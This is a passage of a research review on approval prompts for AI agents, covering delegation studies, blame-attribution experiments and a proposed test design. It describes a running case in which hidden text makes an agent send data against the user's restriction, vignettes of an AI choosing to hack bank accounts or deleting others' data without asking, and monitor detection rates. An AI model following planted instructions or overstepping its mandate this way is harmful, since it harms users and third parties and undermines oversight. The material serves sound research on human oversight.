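The study had only one email task, which differed from the others in several ways. The email could not be unsent, another person would read it, and it represented the student. The task also always came second. The study therefore can't show which of these differences mattered. Each rating came from a single question, and no group used a version of the agent that asked before sending. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for one experiment that assigns people to different levels of confirmation and another that varies reversibility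 and visibility to outsiders separately.

Wanting an agent to ask for confirmation is also different from intending to check its work. Participants' wish to verify the result manually averaged 3.80 for the email and between 3.15 and 3.65 for the other tasks, differences that could be due to chance. Some people may want the prompt mainly to keep the final say, and they could well approve it without reading closely.

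Participants in that study had to give every task to the agent, so it did not measure delegation itself. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), which logged behaviour, found little sign that people hold back from delegating destructive actions. In it, 73 students completed 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users, and 50 of them could use an AI assistant as well as the ordinary menus. Those 50 sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting or looking something up, 0.35 when creating something and 0.25 when updating something. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

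This is weak evidence that people ignore risk. The number of messages is a rough measure of delegation, because someone who has to repeat a request appears to delegate more. The students also had little to lose, and writing to a professor leaves the agent many more choices than deleting a named post. The evidence is clearer that people differed greatly. About half the variation in the number of messages was between participants, and telling one group to rely on the assistant as much as possible increased their use of it only modestly.

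### Reassurance or burden

One prediction is that confirmation gates reassure people, so they hand over tasks they would otherwise have kept. A competing prediction is that answering prompts is a burden, so people hand over less.

A simple calculation shows when each should hold. Let $B$ be the time that a task takes by hand, $q$ the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake, and $L$ the loss from that mistake, also in time. Without a gate, handing over the task is worthwhile if $B > qL$. Now add a gate with $n$ prompts that take time $k$ each, at which the user expects to catch a share $s$ of the mistakes. Handing over is then worthwhile if $B > nk + (1-s)qL$. The gate makes delegation more attractive when

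$$s\,q\,L > n\,k$$

Suppose an email takes ten minutes to write, and an agent writing it has a 2% chance of making a mistake as bad as losing ten hours. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so the user should write the email. If a confirmation prompt takes half a minute and the user expects to catch 80% of mistakes, the total falls to $0.5 + 0.2 \times 12 = 2.9$ minutes, and delegating looks better than writing the email. For a file search in which a mistake wastes only five minutes, the same prompt still takes half a minute but saves only about five seconds on average. Both predictions can therefore be right, for different tasks.

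The decision to delegate depends on how many mistakes people expect to catch, and they may greatly overestimate this. If the user in the email example caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the total would be about 10.9 minutes, and the user would have been better off writing the email without the agent. A gate that reassures people without helping them spot mistakes can therefore increase both delegation and harm.

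People burdened by confirmation prompts may also switch them off with a blanket permission, as many users of Claude Code do, rather than keep the task themselves, as predicted. The agent then does the same work with more autonomy.

### Agents with and without a confirmation step

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, come closest to a direct test. They asked employed adults in Germany to request a business trip through a chatbot. One version submitted the request as soon as it had enough information, and the other first showed the details and waited for approval. The researchers compared 462 people's ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness.

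The confirmation step had no detectable effect on any of the five outcomes. A joint test of all five found a barely significant difference (p = 0.047), but such a test doesn't show whether confirmation made the experience better or worse. The researchers cite a second analysis as support, but it tested confirmation, age and gender together, so it can't show that confirmation alone had an effect.

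With about 230 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations on any scale. So one confirmation did not reassure or annoy people much in this setting. That fits the calculation above, because participants had little to catch and little to read. They played a fictional employee and answered for a trip that nobody would take. The result may not carry over to an agent that spends the user's own money or asks for approval 50 times a day.

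Hennekeuser and colleagues also did not give participants the option of filling in the form themselves, so they measured opinions of the chatbot rather than delegation. *Plan-Then-Execute* has the same limitation, because everyone had to use the agent.

### Control over purchases and other decisions

Experiments on shopping suggest that people are less willing to use an AI that takes decisions away from them. In five experiments with 1,981 people, Otterbring (2023) found that high autonomy in a shopping assistant lowered people's intention to adopt it, apparently because it left them feeling less powerful. *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks to AI* (Ahmad Husairi, 2024) reports three experiments in which people were less likely to adopt an AI when delegating a purchase to it restricted their choices and their say in the decision.

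These results suggest that confirmation gates reassure buyers, since a gate before payment gives the decision back to them. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* likewise said they would use such an agent if it had the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5). But an intention to adopt is still a stated preference, and it doesn't account for the effort of answering prompts week after week.

Other research suggests that more control may not lead people to delegate more. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting in which participants' pay depended on their decisions. People delegated too little even after learning that the agent performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people generally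 prefer to make their own decisions.

A gate might satisfy this preference by leaving the final decision to the user. However, *Self-choice preference* (2021) reports that people under-delegate regardless of their sense of control. If so, a gate that only makes people feel in control may not lead them to delegate more. None of these experiments included a gate, so they provide only indirect evidence about the two predictions.

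### Who starts the delegation

Willingness also depends on whether the user asks for help or the agent offers it. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers, who were less willing to accept help the agent offered than help they had asked for. Unrequested help threatened their self-image, but only when the agent was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among 135 people who judged written scenarios. The threat was greater when the task mattered to the person's identity.

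Pochampally and colleagues report that *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) also found that people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves.

These offers of help differ from an ordinary confirmation gate, where the agent asks about work the user has already handed over. But an agent can use the same kind of prompt to ask for more work. In the invoice case, it might ask whether to send the summary to the auditor, or whether to take over next month's invoices as well. A refusal of the second request may have little to do with risk, so an experiment that counted refusals of either request as refusals at a gate would mix two different reactions.

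### How early experience carries over

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured delegation directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In each of 30 trials, 240 people chose whether to answer a question themselves or let the AI answer, with a bonus that depended on performance. They did ten trials each of checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on pictures. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

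People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a model that included both factors, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher for each 10-point increase in how accurate people thought the AI was, and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in self-confidence.

Their impressions also carried over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. Some of this could be because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. But experience probably had a real effect, because the order of tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new starting belief in a statistical model that excluded people's own estimates.

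Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how an AI's skills vary can reasonably take its record on one task as some evidence of how well it will do on another.

The effect on delegation looks modest. Suppose two users finish a first task with beliefs 50 points apart. They would start the next task about 15 points apart, which would move a 50% chance of delegating to roughly 57%. (This combines two separate estimates, so it is only a rough guide.)

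Within a task, people changed their minds about half as fast as they should have by their own account. The researchers first asked what participants would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. From this they estimated $n_0$, the number of past answers that a person's starting belief was worth. Bayes' rule then gives the proper change after answer $t$:

$$\Delta b_t = \frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

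Here $m_{t-1}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule implies before the answer, and $f_t$ is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who starts at 70% with $n_0 = 9$ should drop by 7 points after a first error, but at the rate in the study they would drop by about 3.6. Random errors in the hypothetical answers pull the estimated rate towards zero, which may explain some of the shortfall.

Slow updating suggests that people won't take a task back after one ordinary mistake, but the kind of mistake matters. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those further from what a sensible person might have said reduced trust and made people less likely to keep using the chatbot.

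Neither study had an approval step, and no experiment on AI agents seems to have tested whether people take tasks back after approving an agent's mistake. The result is hard to predict because such a mistake could lower the user's opinion of both the agent and themselves. In Biswas and colleagues' model, a 10-point fall in belief about the AI and a 10-point fall in self-confidence almost cancel out, lowering the odds of delegating by only about 4%. But that model concerns confidence in doing the task. A user who has just approved a bad email may instead lose confidence in their ability to check one, which would give them a good reason to write the next email themselves.

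## Experiments on who is held responsible

A user who approves an agent's mistake may be held responsible for it. In the invoice case, suppose the user clicks "approve", report.csv reaches the auditor, and a vendor complains about the leak. The user authorised the email, the agent created the file against the user's instructions, a company sold an agent that follows hidden text, and an attacker wrote that text. Fault attribution is how people divide blame or responsibility for a harm among the parties involved.

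Researchers mostly study whom people hold responsible through vignette experiments, in which participants judge short written cases that differ only in the details under test. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers ask and how participants can answer.

### Cause, blame, foreseeability and legal fault

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about four of them separately:

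- **Cause:** how far a party brought about the outcome.
- **Blame:** how much a party is at fault for it.
- **Foreseeability:** how far a party could have seen it coming.
- **Counterfactual:** how likely the outcome would have been without that party's contribution.

People don't give the same answer to all four questions. In one vignette, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants thought the theft depended about equally on the user and the AI, but they rated the user higher than the AI on cause (82 versus 62 out of 100) and especially on blame (87 versus 47).

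Legal fault is narrower than blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught people acting as jurors three tests, simplified from American negligence law. An action counts as legal fault only if a careful party would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened without the action, and harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands meets all three tests if the patient dies of an infection.

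The user in the invoice case clearly meets the second test, because the agent could not have sent the file without approval. Whether the user meets the other two tests depends on what the prompt showed. If it showed only an ordinary file name and an approved recipient, a careful person might well have approved the file too. If it showed that the file came from raw invoice rows, approving it would look careless. A more informative prompt therefore helps users who read it, but makes users who approve without reading easier to blame.

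### How the format shapes the answer

Studies record fault in three main ways. Carro and Lagnado had people rate each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had people place a slider between two parties. Nguyen and colleagues had people divide 100% of the fault among several parties.

A made-up observer shows what each format can miss:

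| Observer's separate ratings | User's share |
|---|---|
| User 30, agent 30 | 50% |
| User 60, agent 60 | 50% |
| User 60, agent 60, developer 60 | 33% |

The observer blames the user twice as much in the second case as in the first, but neither a slider nor percentages would show the change. In the third case, the observer blames the user as much as in the second, but the user's share drops because the observer also blames another party.

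In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed both an AI system and its user more when the system's decision was more harmful. Nyilasy and colleagues detected no effect of severity on how people split responsibility between a human and an AI. These results may only appear to disagree, because people can blame both the human and the AI more without changing how they split responsibility between them.

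Separate ratings also help show when a shift is real. Carro and Lagnado found that adding the developer to the story lowered people's causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. Participants could have rated all three parties at 100, so the scales did not force this drop. If participants had divided 100% among the parties, adding the developer would almost certainly have lowered someone's share.

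Leaving a party off the list of those participants can blame causes a similar problem. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' cases, an unknown scammer plays a fake recording of a woman's voice to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped. Participants could assign fault to the victims, the man who made the recording, the AI system and the company behind it, but not to the scammer. An experiment on the invoice case that left out the attacker would likewise inflate the user's share of the blame.

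### The moral crumple zone and the manual mode

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Someone who approves an agent's actions could easily end up in this position, because their click is often the last human act before the harm.

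It is hard to test whether blame is excessive, because that depends on how much blame the person deserves. But researchers can test whether people blame someone more for having an option that gave them no real control. In four sets of experiments, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when the human lacked the time or ability to do so.

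In the first experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most chose the one with the manual mode, even though the car drove better by itself.

Next, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half were told that the car had no manual mode, and the rest that it had one but the owner had chosen the autonomous mode. Participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and the liability of the owner and the manufacturer, all on seven-point scales. They condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but the manufacturer's rated liability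 was lower when the car had a manual mode. Vignettes about a robot surgeon, an AI that reads X-rays and a stock-picking program gave similar results.

In a further study, 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injures a child. Some learned that the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a human driver, and others that it was equally likely. When the car had a manual mode, people saw the owner as more of a cause and found it easier to imagine the owner preventing the accident. Both judgements were associated with more blame. People blamed the owner even when the AI was the safer driver.

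The shift of liability from manufacturer to owner is consistent with a moral crumple zone, but Dinerstein gives only the direction of these effects, not their size. The owners also differed in more than their control at the moment of the crash, because only the one with a manual mode had chosen not to drive. Observers might have blamed that choice rather than a failure to step in. Blaming the choice still seems unfair if the AI was the better driver, but it is a different mistake from expecting someone to react in an instant.

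### From a manual mode to an approval

An owner who leaves the manual mode unused has chosen to give up control, so they resemble a user who has granted an agent blanket permission more than one who answers a prompt. If an agent with blanket permission deletes a project, observers may well think the user should have left the prompts on, just as they thought the owner should have driven.

A user who clicks "approve" has done more to bring about the harm than either of them, and people can easily imagine the user clicking "refuse" instead. Perceived causation and imagined alternatives were the two judgements linked to blame in the manual-mode studies, so an approver might be blamed even more. But an approver might also be blamed less, because someone who keeps the prompts on may seem more careful than someone who turned them off, and the prompt may have given the user no reason to refuse. The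 manual-mode studies don't show which of these considerations would matter most.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) distinguishes two mistakes in shared control of cars that correspond roughly to the two errors a user can make at a gate. In a missed intervention, one driver makes a mistake and the other fails to correct it, like a user approving a bad action. In a bad intervention, the second driver overrides a correct decision, like a user refusing a good action with harmful results.

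When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. They blamed a human and a machine about equally for a bad intervention (53 and 50 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance). They also blamed machines less under shared control than in fully autonomous cars, where the machine's blame rating averaged 76. Putting a human in the loop may therefore reduce the blame placed on the machine. People also placed some blame on passengers in fully autonomous cars, perhaps for choosing to ride in them. Users who hand a task to an agent without a confirmation gate might likewise be blamed.

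*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closer to testing a gate. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassifies a patient, who then dies. In one version, the system's decisions took effect only if a human authorised them ("in the loop"). In another, a human intervened only when necessary ("on the loop"), and in the third, the system ran without human control ("out of the loop"). Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

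Ratings of the nurse were similar in the first two versions, but both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, presumably because people held the nurse more responsible when the nurse had some control. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when the system ran without human control, while ratings of the system stayed about the same throughout.

This suggests that authorising a decision adds little blame beyond what comes with being able to intervene, which fits the manual-mode results. The two could still differ, because with about 87 people per version, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

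A second experiment with 520 people also varied whether the system met two conditions for meaningful human control: that it responds to the reasons people would consider decisive, and that at least one person understands what it can do and its likely effects. Whether the system met these conditions clearly affected how responsible people held the IT staff and the board, but had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the nurse. So blaming the designers for a bad system did not mean excusing the person who operated it. If the same holds for approval prompts, a user can't count on a prompt's bad design as a defence.

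No vignette experiment seems to have varied only whether the user clicked "approve" while keeping the agent, mistake and prompt the same. *In the loop, out of sync* changed the nurse's whole role, and the manual-mode studies had no approval step. Nyilasy and colleagues list "approval required" policies among the topics for future research.

Results from the mock jurors suggest what such an experiment might find. The jurors judged whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort, factors taken from Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally but more of these factors applied to one, that party got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. A gate gives the user a way to prevent the harm, and perhaps an obligation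 to use it, so it should tend to raise the user's share of the fault.

The factors are much less useful for predicting how large a party's share will be. Parties with the same factors received shares within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% when the shares were shuffled. A gate might therefore add 5 percentage points to a user's share in one case and 40 in another.

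### Human-AI teams in a bank

Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether people blame the human or the AI more. Four studies by Nyilasy and colleagues used vignettes in which an employee processed bank loans with either an AI system or another employee. An internal audit found the team responsible for a mistake, but the vignettes did not reveal which of the two had made it.

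Participants imagined being the first employee or judged that employee as an outsider. In the table, a higher score means more responsibility for the first employee, who was always human:

| Study | Who participants judged | Mistake | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Another person | Falsified financial data | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
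| 2 (602 people) | Another person | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | Loans beyond clients' means | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another person | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 (601 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper's overview puts the largest difference at 14.2 points, but its text gives means that differ by 13.2, and the smaller figure fits the paper's other statistics.)

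All the differences are in the same direction, even when participants had to take the extra responsibility themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because people saw the AI as having less freedom to choose than a human colleague. In their statistical model, this perception accounted for about 5 of the 12 points in the second study. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. How much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect.

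The researchers also argue that with no evidence against either member, the right answer was to split the blame evenly. This seems too strong. An employee who works with an AI system can usually question or override it, and banks normally expect employees to answer for their decisions. Without other information, it is reasonable to suspect that the human failed to check the AI's work. The extra blame for the human could therefore reflect a sensible assumption about who was supposed to be in charge.

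### An AI that chose a harmful method

In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to generate money without saying how. The AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including cause (80.4 versus 42.2), blame (78.4 versus 45.0) and foreseeability (67.9 versus 38.1). They also thought the theft was less likely to have happened without the AI than without the user.

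A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided:

| Version | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Foreseeability: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chooses both | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

The result reversed when the user specified the harmful method. It made little difference whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal. People seem to have cared mainly about who chose the harmful method.

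An approval falls between the first two versions because the agent proposes the method and the user accepts it. Approving a prompt that read "transfer money out of these strangers' accounts" would be almost the same as ordering the theft. A user who approved "run script" would know little more than someone who only asked for money. What the prompt shows therefore probably affects blame as well as detection.

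### Why the two sets of results differ

One difference is that the bank vignettes gave no sign of who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on general beliefs about humans and AI systems. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party did, which left much less room for such beliefs.

The AI in the hacking vignette also broke an obvious rule, while the user made a harmless request. People tend to see whoever broke a norm as more of a cause. In the bank case, the audit blamed the team as a whole, so neither member stood out as the wrongdoer.

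The results also depend on the comparison group. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human paired with an AI to a human paired with another human, while Carro and Lagnado compared the AI with the user in the same story. A user could therefore get less blame than the AI but more than if the assistant had been human. In the first bank study, people paired with an AI gave themselves slightly less than 50 out of 100, but this was more than people paired with a colleague gave themselves.

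Carro and Lagnado's third study supports this. They swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. People saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the two made the same decision or performed the same action. An AI may therefore get less blame than a human assistant would for the same act, which is consistent with the bank studies.

An approval log often shows who proposed and who accepted the action that led to a failure at a confirmation gate. A case with a good log should be more like the hacking vignette, and a case without one should be more like the bank case. In the invoice case, the agent broke the user's restriction, which should shift blame towards the agent or its developer. But a complete log would also show the user's click, which has no equivalent in the hacking vignette.

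In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people on another arrangement, in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. They chose it partly because earlier work had concentrated on single agents or on machines under human supervision. A person who approves an agent's actions is supervising it, so these studies are less relevant to confirmation gates than to cases in which a user and an agent work on the same files and each make a mistake.

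These experiments concern harm, but people may divide credit differently. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of drivers with navigation aids. People held an AI assistant partly responsible for both good and bad outcomes, but credited it more often than they blamed it. If people judge agents the same way, a user who carefully checks every request could share the credit for successes and still take much of the blame for the one mistake they miss.

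### Mock jurors and the AI's share of fault

American law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so it can't be a defendant or pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the fault they would otherwise give to the AI. Each of 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, judged two of four cases involving a loss of $100,000. They first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided 100% among the other three.

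After answers that failed an attention check were excluded, 69 of 190 participants (36%) had assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants did so in 97 of 389 individual judgements. This was more common in the two cases where the AI had helped cause the harm (40% and 37%) than in the others (16% and 10%).

One case resembles a missing confirmation gate. Two business owners share a server, and one of them asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full and deletes old data without asking him for approval. Most of the data belongs to the other owner. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Because the AI never asked for approval, the experiment cannot show how much of the fault would have moved to the user if he had approved the deletion.

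When the AI could no longer bear fault, its share had to go somewhere. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the share goes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer, and they measured it in two ways. Three participants who started with identical answers in another case show the difference:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
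| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share of the fault. Participant A assigned all of that share to the deployer, so there was no leakage. Participants B and C added fault to the victim and the user, so both show absolute leakage.

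The proportional measure instead compares the second answer with what would happen if the three remaining shares simply grew until they added up to 100%. If $a$ is the AI's share and $s_j$ is party $j$'s first share, the expected second share is

$$\tilde{s}_j = \frac{100\,s_j}{100 - a}$$

For the user, this is $100 \times 35 / 85$, or about 41%. Participant B gave the user 41%, so B's answer shows no proportional leakage. Participant C gave the user 45% and the victim 25%. The victim's expected share was 12%, so C's answer also shows leakage by this measure.

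By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%). It leaked only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, which excludes two judgements that had given the AI all the fault, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). It leaked only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10, and to both in 3.

The 73% figure is useful to someone who thinks companies should be held responsible for everything their AI systems do. But it is weak evidence that jurors want to blame users, because even someone who leaves the balance among the three parties unchanged will usually count as leaking blame.

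The 27% figure avoids this problem, but it also needs a comparison. In the 26 judgements without absolute leakage, participants generally gave the deployer most or all of the AI's share, usually more than rescaling would. So they may have moved fault towards the deployer about as often as away from it. No group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may only reflect second thoughts.

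How much a user owes can depend on both their share of the fault and the liability rule. Suppose jurors assign 10% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to a user who approved an agent's action, 90% to the deployer, and none to the victim. If each defendant pays only their own share, the user owes $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either defendant, so the user could have to pay all $100,000 if the deployer had no money.

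In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained such rules to participants and showed them how their percentages would affect the payments. Participants changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements under rules with a sharp threshold and 3 of 131 under rules without a sharp one. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another, so the study's percentages do not predict verdicts.

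### How responsible approvers feel

The studies above all ask people to judge written cases. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) instead measured how responsible people felt after making decisions themselves. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

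The correct action was available in each of the first nine rounds, but in the last round every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ detectably from one another. The group with one action also felt they had contributed less to the crash. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups.

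Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice, and that two options can be enough. The results of the last round fit this conclusion well. Nobody could have prevented the crash, but the groups with a choice felt more responsible for it. People may therefore judge their own responsibility by apparent rather than real control, much as observers did in the manual-mode studies.

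Another explanation is that the groups had made different numbers of mistakes. People with only one action available could hardly go wrong in the first nine rounds unless they rejected it or ran out of time. The three groups with a choice could choose badly, and they did worse on average. These three groups were about equally accurate and felt about equally responsible, so their sense of responsibility could have come from their earlier mistakes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone a single round, or by comparing people who had made the same number of mistakes.

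A typical confirmation gate resembles the version of the drone task with one available action, because the user can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes. If that comparison holds, users may not feel very responsible for what they approve. But refusing left the drone in trouble, and participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. A user who refuses to send an email usually has time to fix it, so refusing is a real option and the user may feel more responsible than the drone overseers did.

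Observers are likely to hold an approver more responsible than the approver does. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, people gave a human who worked with an AI 64 out of 100 points for responsibility when judging someone else, but 56 when imagining themselves in that position. The gap was about as large in all-human teams, so it is not specific to AI. It could be wider at a confirmation gate, because observers in the hospital vignettes did not seem to hold a nurse who authorised decisions any less responsible than one who could step in freely.

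If approvers do feel less responsible, they may read requests less carefully, which could contribute to the low detection rates in experiments with planted actions. Faas and colleagues found that people decided faster when only one action was available, but this could be because they had less to compare and the action was correct in nine rounds out of ten. To directly measure the gap between how responsible approvers feel and how responsible observers hold them, researchers would have to ask both groups about the same approval on the same scale. They could do this alongside a vignette that varies whether the user approved.

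## A worked plan for testing gates and displays together

None of the experiments described so far varied the confirmation gate and the uncertainty display together. The following plan shows how researchers could do so. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are made up unless they come from a named study.

### The session

Each participant spends about an hour supervising a simulated office agent that handles invoices, email and shared files. The agent takes 60 harmless actions and one planted unsafe action, about 1.6% of the total. Participants expect a bonus for finished tasks and a deduction if the agent does damage, so they have a reason both to keep the work moving and to check it. The agent's actions have no effect outside the simulation.

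A computer randomly assigns the planted action to be either the 10th or the 55th. Everyone goes through the same number of actions, so people who click quickly can't be overrepresented among those who see the planted action late, which could have happened in Anthropic's study.

For half of the participants, the planted action is already in the agent's plan. For the other half, it enters later through hidden instructions, as in the invoice case. The study uses both kinds because the first alone would favour plan approval and the second alone would make it look useless.

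The planted action also has to fit the task. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were more willing to grant permission when a request matched what they had asked the agent to do, so an out-of-place command would be too easy to catch. People with no stake in the result should write these actions. Similarly, the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

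### Four gates and three displays

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four gates:

| Gate | When the agent waits for approval |
|---|---|
| Every action | Before each of the 61 actions |
| Risky actions only | Before any action that an automated rule flags |
| Plan only | Once, before it starts work |
| None | Never |

All four groups can watch a list of the agent's actions and press a stop button.

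The rule for flagging risky actions has to make realistic mistakes, because a rule that always flagged the planted action would give this gate an unfair advantage. The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger is one candidate. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 violations and 120 harmless cases. It raised an alert for 107 violations and reported missing evidence for another six. For the harmless cases, it raised five alerts and reported missing evidence twice. If the agent asked the user whenever the monitor did either, the gate would cover 94% of violations and interrupt about 6% of harmless actions, which is three or four interruptions per session. The monitor had complete records of the agent's actions, so it would probably do worse in many real products.

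The researchers also assign each participant to one of three groups. One group sees no uncertainty display. The other two see a "low confidence" mark beside some actions, in the list and in any prompt or plan. The informative display marks 70% of planted actions and 20% of harmless ones. The uninformative display marks 20% of each at random.

The uninformative display shows how much of any benefit comes from general caution. Suppose the results at one gate were as follows:

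| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3% | 0.80 |
| Uninformative | 24% | 8% | 0.70 |
| Informative | 40% | 8% | 1.15 |

The display's information raised refusals of unsafe requests by 16 percentage points. The middle row shows that meaningless marks alone raised them by another 10, because the marks made people refuse more requests of both kinds. Without that row, the information would seem to account for all 26 points.

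### What to measure

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Harm carried out | Whether the planted action ran |
| Legitimate work blocked | Harmless actions refused, and tasks left unfinished |
| Time | Minutes spent reading and deciding, kept separate from waiting |
| Workload | Raw NASA-TLX, halfway through and at the end |
| Prompts switched off | Whether, when and for which actions |
| Delegation next time | How many of five further tasks the person hands to the agent |

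The main outcome is harm carried out, because it means the same thing with every gate. Participants with no gate can't refuse an action but may still stop the agent in time, so refusal rates would not be comparable across gates. For the last outcome, participants can do the five tasks by hand, and their pay depends on the results.

### People who switch the prompts off

Participants must be free to turn off prompts or choose "don't ask again", as many Claude Code users do. An experiment that forced everyone to answer every prompt would test a gate that many people don't use.

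The main analysis then has to keep everyone in the group to which the researchers assigned them, including people who switched the prompts off. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving these people out could reverse the result:

| | Every action | Risky actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Switched prompts off before the planted action | 40% | 10% |
| Harm stopped, among those who kept prompts on | 30% | 25% |
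| Harm stopped, among everyone assigned | 18% | 22.5% |

The last row assumes that people who switched the prompts off stopped no actions. Asking about every action looks better among people who kept the prompts on, but asking only about risky actions prevents more harm overall. People who kept the prompts on may also have been more careful from the start, so the groups would no longer be random if we compared only those people across gates.

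### When unsafe requests are rare

Most tests of approval prompts include far more unsafe requests than people meet in ordinary use. With the ledger, participants refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of safe ones. Here is what the same reviewer would do with 10,000 requests:

| | Half unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
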